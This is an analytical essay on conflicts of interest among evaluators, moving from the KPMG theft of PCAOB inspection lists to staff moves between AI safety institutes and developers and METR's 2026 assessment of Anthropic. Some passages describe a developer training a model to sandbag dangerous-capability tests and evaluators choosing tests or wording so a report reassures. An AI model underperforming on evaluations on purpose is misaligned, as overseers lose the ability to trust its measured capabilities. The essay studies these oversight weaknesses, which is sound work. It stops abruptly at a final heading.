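An audit is an outside accountant's check of a company's financial statements. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and reports any deficiencies, such as cases where the auditor did too little work to support its opinion.

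Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits a year and 400 of them are deficient. If inspectors pick 50 at random, they will find about 20 deficient ones and conclude that the firm has a serious problem. If the firm learns in advance which 50 they picked and fixes those audits, the inspectors will find nothing wrong, although about 380 deficient audits remain. In practice the PCAOB chooses audits using confidential analyses, and a firm that knew the criteria could guess many of the selections, so the PCAOB has to protect the criteria as well as the list of audits.

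### The first recruit

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, is the fullest official account of the case. KPMG's inspection results were getting worse. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% a year earlier. The rate reached 54% in 2014, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, which draws on testimony from the later criminal trial.

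KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000. Before he left the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied confidential files onto a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, what inspectors would focus on in each, and the criteria for choosing which audits to inspect.

Partners asked Sweet about the inspection plans over lunch on his first day. He testified that David Middendorf, who ran audit quality at KPMG, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to. Within days, Sweet's supervisor, Thomas Whittle, had the full list of planned inspections and had forwarded it to Middendorf.

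The 2015 list came too late to be very useful, because KPMG had already locked its files on all but two of the audits. Sweet instead explained to some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare for the inspectors' questions. He also passed the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG was paying to predict the 2016 sample. In April 2016 he sent a colleague confidential PCAOB comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win business from a different Spanish bank.

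### Inspectors who hoped to follow him

Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, was still a PCAOB inspector and wanted to join him. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2019), Sweet told her on 11 May 2015 that he was about to hand her CV to Whittle. On 12 May he asked her for a confidential document about KPMG's audits, and she sent it the same day. About two weeks later she told the PCAOB's ethics staff that she had recused herself from work on KPMG because she was seeking a job there.

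The recusal came too late to protect that document, and the leaks continued. On 17 June, Holder told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled one of its planned KPMG inspections, and Sweet immediately told Whittle. KPMG offered Holder a job in July.

Sweet also described some leniency of the traditional kind. He testified that Holder phoned him while she was inspecting a KPMG audit to ask whether she should cite a possible problem. He said he advised her not to, and she agreed. He also said that another inspector sent him a CV and then went easy on KPMG. This is unusually direct testimony about job-seeking inspectors, but Sweet had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, and the SEC's findings against KPMG and Holder include neither episode.

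The most useful leak came from Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who was angry about missing a promotion. In March 2016 he phoned Holder, by then at KPMG, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Wada was assigned to a different audit firm at the time but, according to Sweet's testimony, had found the names in an internal database. Taking him off KPMG's inspections had therefore not stopped him from getting confidential information about them.

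### What KPMG did with the list

KPMG had already issued its opinions on these clients, but auditors then had 45 days to finish assembling their files. Middendorf, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt, arranged a second review of the files on seven banks from Wada's list. Britt told colleagues it was routine work covering 35 banks. The reviewers, including Sweet and Holder, suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to make.

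KPMG's usual weakness in auditing banks was checking loan-loss allowances, the sums banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad. In 2016 the inspectors did not criticize its work on the general allowance, and they picked out two of the reviewed audits as so good that the PCAOB wanted to learn from them. Whittle began to worry that, without another leak, deficiencies would return the following year and be hard to explain.

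After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances in six of them. The leaked sample had drawn no criticism. The comparison is rough, because these were different banks and the inspectors may have looked harder once they knew about the cheating, but the size of the difference suggests that the leaked sample was badly misleading about KPMG's work.

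Sweet testified that the secret review uncovered very significant deficiencies in one audit and that KPMG changed its conclusion. Investors in that company probably benefited, but KPMG did not do the same extra review for banks that were missing from the list.

### Discovery and penalties

In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for the new year. The next day he sent her his CV and wrote, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG." He suggested some KPMG partners he had inspected in Tokyo as references and said one of them respected his approach. He was giving KPMG stolen information while seeking a job there on his reputation as a good inspector.

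In February he passed on a list of 47 names that Holder believed was final. This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more than the paperwork. The SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) quotes Middendorf as calling the information "too good not to use". But when Sweet warned one partner that her audit was on the list, she suspected where he had got the information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. Holder deleted text messages, and Sweet burned documents on his barbecue.

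In June 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty that also covered widespread cheating on the firm's internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC barred Holder and Whittle from practising before it as accountants. The PCAOB later fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff, a record fine according to Compliance Week's *All Jeffrey Wada articles*.

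The criminal cases collapsed. Prosecutors charged six people, and four pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud, which is using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

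The main question in their appeals was whether an inspection list is property. The trial judge had thought so because the PCAOB spent time and money making the lists. In December 2022, however, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in another case that a federal health agency's confidential plans were not property. In July 2023, prosecutors conceded in a sworn statement, filed with the court's *Motion Information Statement*, that the same reasoning applied to the PCAOB's lists, which had value only for regulating. The court sent the case back that December so that prosecutors could drop the charges, as Rollins reported in *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* (2023).

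Those who had pleaded guilty then asked for the same treatment. The judge cleared Britt in January 2024 (*United States v. Middendorf*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024). Although Holder had already served eight months, none of the six still had a conviction by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

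The courts found that this fraud law does not cover the leaks, not that the leaks never happened. The law might also not cover leaked test plans from a government body that tests AI models. A private evaluation body could perhaps argue that its tests are commercial property.

### What the recruit knows

Whittle and Sweet both testified that Whittle told Sweet he was most valuable to KPMG on the day he arrived and would become less valuable after that. Sweet's value came from what he knew about the PCAOB, and he would have known the same things even if all his findings had been fair.

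In the earlier model, a strict report lowered an evaluator's chance of a job by 4 percentage points. If her inside knowledge raises that chance by 20 points whether her report is strict or lenient, a strict report still lowers it by 4, so the knowledge gives her no new reason to be lenient. It does make the developer more eager to hire her. A look-back review of her reports would find nothing wrong, because the harm is to future tests.

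Some of this knowledge, such as a list of the audits to be inspected, stops being useful once the inspections are over, which is one argument for a cooling-off period. Knowing what inspectors look for, and what satisfies them, stays useful longer. It can lead to better audits or only to better paperwork, and researchers disagree about which is more common.

Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, studied hiring by the largest audit firms. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* gives figures from an early version, which followed 104 people who moved from PCAOB inspection jobs to senior posts at 11 firms and used data from 2,361 inspections. Firms usually hired one PCAOB inspector over 18 months, but a firm with about 16 deficiencies rather than 9 hired roughly one more in the 18 months that followed. Firms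 that hired more inspectors had fewer deficiencies later.

The improvement tended to come the year after the hiring. The researchers took this as a sign of legitimate expertise, since a stolen list should help at once, while training colleagues takes time. The KPMG case weakens this argument. Sweet arrived too late in 2015 to change most of that year's files, and the cheating improved results in 2016, so anyone looking only at timing would have mistaken the cheating for expertise. The researchers also compared these recruits with people from the board that writes American accounting standards, who knew accounting but not the PCAOB's methods. Hiring them was not linked to better inspection results. The benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the PCAOB, though this comparison can't separate honest knowledge from leaks.

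In the published version, Hendricks and colleagues found no significant link between these hires and better audits. They concluded that former PCAOB staff know how to perform and document audit work to inspectors' satisfaction, which does not necessarily make a client's accounts more reliable.

*Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?* (Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex, 2024) reached a more favourable result, finding that clients of firms that hired PCAOB staff had to correct their published accounts less often, with further signs of improvement among the riskiest clients. In George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024), Maex suggested that one reason is that inspectors see the practices of many firms, while many audit partners have known only their own. But a firm that recruits inspectors after a bad report is probably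 trying other remedies too, and neither study can fully separate the effects of those remedies from the effect of the hiring. The evidence that these recruits help a firm pass inspections is stronger than the evidence that they improve its audits.

A developer that hires someone from an evaluator could gain similar knowledge. The new hire may know unpublished test tasks, how her old colleagues grade the answers, and the score at which they would call a model dangerous. The developer could use this to train a model to do badly on the test's dangerous tasks while leaving similar abilities intact. Her knowledge could also distort the results without any intention to cheat. If she is hired to build internal safety tests, she will naturally build the kind she knows, and her new colleagues will fix whatever problems those tests find. The next model may then pass the outside evaluation partly because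 the two sets of tests are alike. Evaluators often reuse tests from one model to the next, so this knowledge may stay useful for longer than a yearly inspection list. However, a developer may see many of the tasks anyway when an evaluator runs them on the developer's servers.

### What a confidentiality duty can cover

PCAOB employees had to certify that they were following ethics rules against disclosing confidential information, and the rules still applied after they left. The rules gave the SEC grounds to punish Holder, but they did not prevent the leaks.

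AI evaluation bodies hold two kinds of secrets, the developers' and their own. METR has published an outline of its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may know which developer it belongs to, and they refer to it by an animal codename. Someone who left METR for OpenAI could therefore reveal little about an unreleased Anthropic model unless they had helped evaluate it. METR shares its own tasks and methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. This is sensible for an organisation that depends on developers' trust, but it leaves the tests less protected than the developers' secrets. Publishing a test removes the risk of a leak but lets any developer train on it. The outline does not cover employees' obligations to METR after they leave, although their contracts may.

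A confidentiality duty works best for things a person can copy or recite, such as Sweet's files or the names Wada read out over the phone. It is much harder to apply to judgement. Suppose a former evaluator's new colleagues have time to fix only one of two weaknesses before an outside test and ask her which matters more. She can answer "the second" without disclosing any confidential fact, and she may not know how much of that answer comes from remembering the unpublished tests.

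## Moves between government AI institutes and developers

The government institutes that test frontier models in the United States and Britain have much less power than the regulator KPMG recruited from, which could inspect the firm's audits and fine its partners. Developers give the institutes access voluntarily and can release a model whatever the tests find. Even so, the American institute's first director and the man it hired to design its tests now have roles at Anthropic and OpenAI.

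### From OpenAI to government and back

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He led its research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and helped develop a now standard training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. In 2021 he founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and started a project to test developers' models. The project later became part of METR.

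In April 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute as Head of AI Safety. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and advise on reducing the risks. He therefore had a lot of influence over which dangers the government looked for, but he could not stop a company from releasing a model. He left Anthropic's oversight body when he took the job, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

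On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), the committee has final authority over the release of new models, so Christiano may now have more power to stop a dangerous OpenAI model than he had in government. He also attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described the two roles as a seat on both boards.

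He seems to have kept his government post. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI, the institute's successor, and promised that he would recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, which would make little sense if he had left. Axios, however, referred to the post in the past tense.

The recusal rightly covers every company's models. An official with a seat on OpenAI's board might be too hard on Anthropic as well as too easy on OpenAI, and he would see competitors' models before their release. But a recusal applies only to future work. Christiano presumably already knows much about how the government tests OpenAI's rivals and what it found, and he will have to keep that out of his advice to the committee.

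Christiano has also criticised developers, including OpenAI, for not being on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a company that hires its critics gives later evaluators less reason to be lenient. But the model concerns what evaluators report about the company's products, and an evaluator can criticise the industry in public while being lenient about a particular AI system in private. Without Christiano's government findings on OpenAI, outsiders can't tell how strict he was.

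### The director who joined Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly was an economic adviser to President Biden and worked on his executive order on AI. She became the institute's director in February 2024, according to TIME. During her year in charge, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Kelly left in early February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. She joined Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast. She is Head of Beneficial Deployments there, and Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her work as ensuring that AI benefits everyone. This does not sound like a testing job, so Anthropic probably did not hire her mainly for her technical knowledge of the government's tests.

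A director could help a company most through the terms of its agreement with the institute, such as how early the testers get a model and who may see the results. The institute dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in the same year, and its director later joined Anthropic. The move alone is not evidence that Anthropic got easier terms than OpenAI, but anyone with both agreements could check.

### Developers' staff who joined the institutes

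In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, which tests both companies' models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. An official said the department had decided to go in another direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes Burns's removal, after four days, to his ties to Anthropic.

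If that is the reason, officials treated a past job as a disqualification. Evidence from credit ratings mildly supports the opposite view, since analysts who had once worked at investment banks rated their old employers' deals more accurately than their colleagues did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months.

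Britain's AI Security Institute also has senior staff who came from developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They presumably have a lot of influence over what the institute tests, but no power to block a model's release.

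Press coverage of the revolving door often includes people who never tested models. Financial News mentions Matt Clifford, who stepped down as chair of a British research funding agency on 7 September 2026 and joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July. Such people may help a company understand or influence policy, but their earlier jobs did not involve writing the test reports that a conflict of interest might distort.

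### Counting the moves

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants to keep industry figures out of senior government jobs, has tracked a related set of moves. By August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified more than 100 senior Biden officials who later joined the AI industry. The group searched for former officials who worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, judged seniority from job titles, and checked each career against professional biographies and government records. In a companion article, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), it counted 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

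Few of these people are likely to have been evaluators. The officials come from across the executive branch, and the "AI industry" includes chip makers, lobby groups, consultancies and investment firms.

The method also can't show what share of officials make such moves, because it starts with those who did. Suppose one agency loses six people in a year and another loses 50, and five from each join developers. A search of the developers' staff would find five people from each agency, although developers hired 83% of the first agency's leavers and only 10% of the second's.

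Pirate Wires instead started with 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and looked at what they were doing now. It found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. This is compatible with the Revolving Door Project's count, because a small share of a large administration can still be a hundred people. But the Pirate Wires list also covers policy staff, and it concentrates on those the publication thought likely to matter in future.

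The Commerce Department named seven people to the American institute's leadership team in early 2024. At least two of them, Kelly and Christiano, now have roles at frontier developers. A third, the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich, left in January 2025 and planned to return to his university post. Two out of seven is 29%, but one different decision would have changed that figure by 14 percentage points, and leaders may have quite different job prospects from the people who run the tests. Reich (2025) said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that, as far as he knew, the vast majority of the staff hired under Biden were still at the institute.

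Researchers could extend this count with old staff pages, press releases and career profiles, much as deHaan and colleagues did for SEC lawyers. They would still miss testers whose names never appeared in public and people who keep no online profile. They might also miss someone like Christiano, who took a role at a developer without leaving government. Career profiles also don't usually show which companies' models a person tested, or whether that person applied for a job at one of those companies and was turned down.

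### Leniency without the power to block

According to Reich, the American institute ran a narrow set of tests while he was there, mostly on dangers to national security such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Detailed agreements covered how it would get access to models and when it could share what it learned. The institute did not write regulations, and its staff were careful to say that they were not certifying models as safe.

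By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June an executive order authorised the National Security Agency to decide which models are advanced enough to need government review, but developers still choose whether to submit them, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains.

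An evaluator who can't block a release can still help a developer through her choice of tests. Suppose she has a week with a new model that breaks into 5% of the test networks when given an hour per task, and 40% when given a day and better tools. She could run only the one-hour tests and write an accurate, reassuring report. She would also have a good excuse, because a week is short and the longer tests are expensive.

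She could also choose wording that helps the company. For example, she could write "We found no evidence of serious biological risk" and leave out which tests she had no time to run, which would make the result sound much better. Reich worried that people would treat the institute's tests as a stamp of safety. He thought companies wanted government testing partly because it let them say they weren't grading their own homework, and partly because it might protect them legally after an accident. So a vague report from a respected government office could help a developer more than no report.

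Finally, the institute might hold a report back until after the launch, or never publish it. This does less damage if the evaluator has privately told the developer about the problem and the developer fixes it. It matters more if the developer disagrees with her, because she has no veto and must persuade somebody else, such as a minister or a large customer, who can't act on a warning they have never seen.

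CAISI's staff could be lenient with developers even if none of them wanted to work for one. According to its parent agency, NIST (2025), CAISI is also supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its staff need to stay on good terms with developers to fill that role, and because a company that resents its treatment can withdraw from the tests.

### Findings that outsiders cannot see

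In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter praised the centre's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

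Those findings about DeepSeek are of little use for studying the revolving door. American officials are unlikely to want jobs there, so they risk little by criticising the company and may impress its American competitors. A proper test would need their findings on companies that might hire them.

By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. Congress had started asking in August why the reports had stopped.

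This means outsiders can't repeat the patent study using recent CAISI work, because they can't compare how a tester who joined OpenAI and a colleague who stayed judged the same models. Publishing the reports would allow that comparison only if they identified who made each judgement.

Secrecy may also make leniency more attractive to evaluators. If only the developer being tested sees the findings, a strict evaluator risks offending a possible future employer without impressing any of its rivals.

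Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry, although others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. If a political appointee softened a report, a researcher comparing the published versions might wrongly blame the tester's career plans. Someone with access to the original drafts could tell which had happened, so Congress or an internal reviewer may be able to study the question even though outsiders can't.

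### Whether the moves do harm

The Revolving Door Project sees these hires as one of the industry's tools for getting weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Its examples include a former defence official who now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and a former Homeland Security official who runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Government contacts are very likely part of why companies hire people for such jobs. The group also points to federal lobbying, on which OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, excluding payments to outside firms.

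This is reasonable evidence that the companies want influence, but not that anybody did them a favour before leaving government. The group mainly worries that these people will return to power under a future Democratic president.

In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, also complained about Biden staff who had gone to Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. Contacts in one administration can become a liability in the next. If Burns lost his job over his ties to Anthropic, the company's connections did not protect him and may have counted against him. Officials who hope to be hired for their contacts can't be sure those contacts will still be useful after an election, so they have slightly less reason to be lenient now.

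Defenders of the moves compare them with those between Wall Street, the SEC and the Treasury. They argue that few people understand a specialised industry, and that most who do have worked in it or will. They would rather judge evaluators by their decisions than by where they have worked or whom they know. Critics reply that, besides the risk of individual favours, evaluators who share the developers' background may share their blind spots and test for the same failures. They add that these evaluators have to defend their verdicts to friends at the companies. Because many decisions are secret, critics also think it fair to count personal ties as evidence when judging evaluators.

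Personal ties are usually weak evidence of bias. Financial News reported that Christiano lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in the mid-2010s. If one evaluator in five is too lenient towards a company, and lenient evaluators are one and a half times as likely as others to have an old friend there, then learning of a friendship raises the probability of leniency from 20% to about 27%. That might be a reason to give the case to someone else, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a particular evaluator was biased. Christiano's friendship would also predict that he would favour Anthropic, but he joined the board of its rival.

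None of the lawyers in the SEC study joined a firm they had faced in court, so the comparison with CAISI is less reassuring than it sounds. A CAISI tester's most obvious future employers are the companies whose models she tests. Her position is closer to that of the patent examiners, who favoured the firms that later hired them. The need for expertise is a good reason to allow the moves, but it does not make favouritism unlikely. The defenders are right that evaluators are best judged by their decisions, but only people inside the government can currently judge CAISI's evaluators that way.

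CAISI is also small enough for a single departure to matter, whether or not the move biased anyone. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If it spent all of that on salaries at the middle of METR's advertised range, it could employ about 25 people.

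## METR's assessments of Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can no longer read CAISI's findings on American models, but METR publishes its assessments of developers. In November 2026, METR disclosed that a member of the team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job with the company. This is probably the best-documented case in AI of the conflict of interest that the economists modeled.

### Six evaluators in Anthropic's offices

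Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators lasting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people. Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace, and they can use its internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. In a similar but smaller exercise that spring, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

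Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has required removals and whether any finding depends heavily on the removed material.

Anthropic also said that it wants evaluators to have expertise and be independent, meaning that they should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic could meet this definition of independence, since she would not yet own shares or draw a salary from the company.

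Working inside the company probably strengthens both effects in the earlier model. Anthropic's staff can watch an embedded evaluator work for weeks, so they learn far more about her skill than they would from a published report. They also learn which objections were hers. Anthropic is therefore the employer best able to recognise her skill and the one with most reason to resent a strict report.

### An estimate of about two

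METR's most ambitious assessment began before the October announcement. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units of text used to meter model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

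METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explained that this interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models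 from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress had doubled, AI would have supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

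An evaluator who wanted a higher or lower figure could have found a reasonable argument for it at several of these steps. Readers would normally guard against this by checking the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that it included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

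A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. This time METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A possible conflict of interest on the team therefore matters more than it would if anyone could repeat the analysis.

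### Criticism of Anthropic's own reports

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its staff's use of models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

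On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

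A third review came out with the November assessment. Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, which was less confident. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

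Both descriptions of 1.97 are true. The imaginary evaluator whose model failed nine times in ten faced the same choice of wording, and here METR, the outside evaluator, publicly preferred the less comfortable option. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

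### The offer that an evaluator declined

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's disclosures, someone on the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down its offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses the episode as an example of someone seeking a job at a company while evaluating it. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written several criticisms of AI evaluation bodies, pointed out that METR had still answered "No" on a standard checklist that asks whether any evaluator simultaneously works for the developer. The answer was accurate, because the evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic but did not work there, and METR disclosed the talks separately. Bak-Coleman's entry on the episode does not mention the colleague's review or that the evaluator turned the job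 down.

The refusal is reassuring about the person's motives, but it does not settle whether the talks affected the work, because an evaluator can be influenced by a job she later decides not to take. If the person declined in August, before the team had reached any conclusions, the talks probably had little effect on those conclusions. If the offer was still open in October, while the team was deciding between "around twice" and something milder, the person had a strong incentive to consider what Anthropic would think. Even after refusing one offer, someone may want another in a year or two.

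Asking a colleague to review the work is a weaker safeguard than recusing the person from the assessment. A reviewer can check a calculation or query a sentence that sounds too generous, but is less likely to notice an interview question that nobody asked or a data request that nobody pressed. But a team of two or three full-time equivalents cannot easily spare someone who has spent weeks learning how Anthropic measures its models. Keeping that person and checking their work may have produced a better report than replacing them, especially if their part in it was small.

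A researcher who tracked METR's staff the way deHaan and colleagues tracked SEC lawyers would count this evaluator as having stayed, even though the evaluator came closer to a job at a developer than most of their colleagues may ever get. Without the disclosure, outsiders could not correct that mistake.

Anthropic made the offer after METR had publicly criticised the company's reasoning in May. This is mild evidence that working for a strict evaluator does not make someone unemployable. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that this person had argued for the criticism. A single offer to someone whose views are unknown is also far from the visible pattern of rewards in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

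### Why critical findings leave the question open

METR's defenders can reasonably argue that a captured evaluator would not have accused its host of understating the pace of its research. The findings are evidence against the idea that the hope of a job turns a damning report into a clean one, but they are much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. For example, the team might have estimated 2.3 without the talks and settled on 2 with them, and readers would have seen a critical report either way.

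The tone of the report is weak evidence of whether the job talks influenced the assessment. Suppose there was initially a 30% chance that they did. Suppose also that an uninfluenced team would have written something critical 90% of the time, and an influenced one 75% of the time, because only one member had a conflict and the evidence pointed strongly in one direction. A critical report would then lower the probability of influence from 30% to about 26%.

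It is also unclear whether an evaluator hoping to please future colleagues at Anthropic would have argued for 1.5 or 2.5. A high figure suggests that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold. But Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern in September, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Bak-Coleman calls the report the "pre-IPO assessment" because it came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would presumably like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

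METR's complaint that the August wording gave the public the less informative of two true statements is better evidence of its independence than the estimate itself, because the complaint is harder to explain as flattery. But the complaint came from a team, and the person with the offer may have supported it, opposed it or had nothing to do with it.

The talks could even have made the report stricter. Under the human-capital hypothesis, an evaluator who wanted to impress Anthropic might have worked harder and found more. METR's staff may also lean towards alarming conclusions because the organisation recruits people who worry about AI and depends on donors, many of whom probably share that worry. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported a figure of 2, and the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models would have made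 a less striking headline. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Both explanations are plausible, but a critic who suspected METR of exaggeration would want more evidence than the redactions allow.

Leniency may also affect what an evaluator examines. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Nothing connects this decision to the job talks, but an evaluator who did not want to annoy Anthropic might have objected less firmly, and readers could not detect that from the wording of the finished report.

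### What comparison would help

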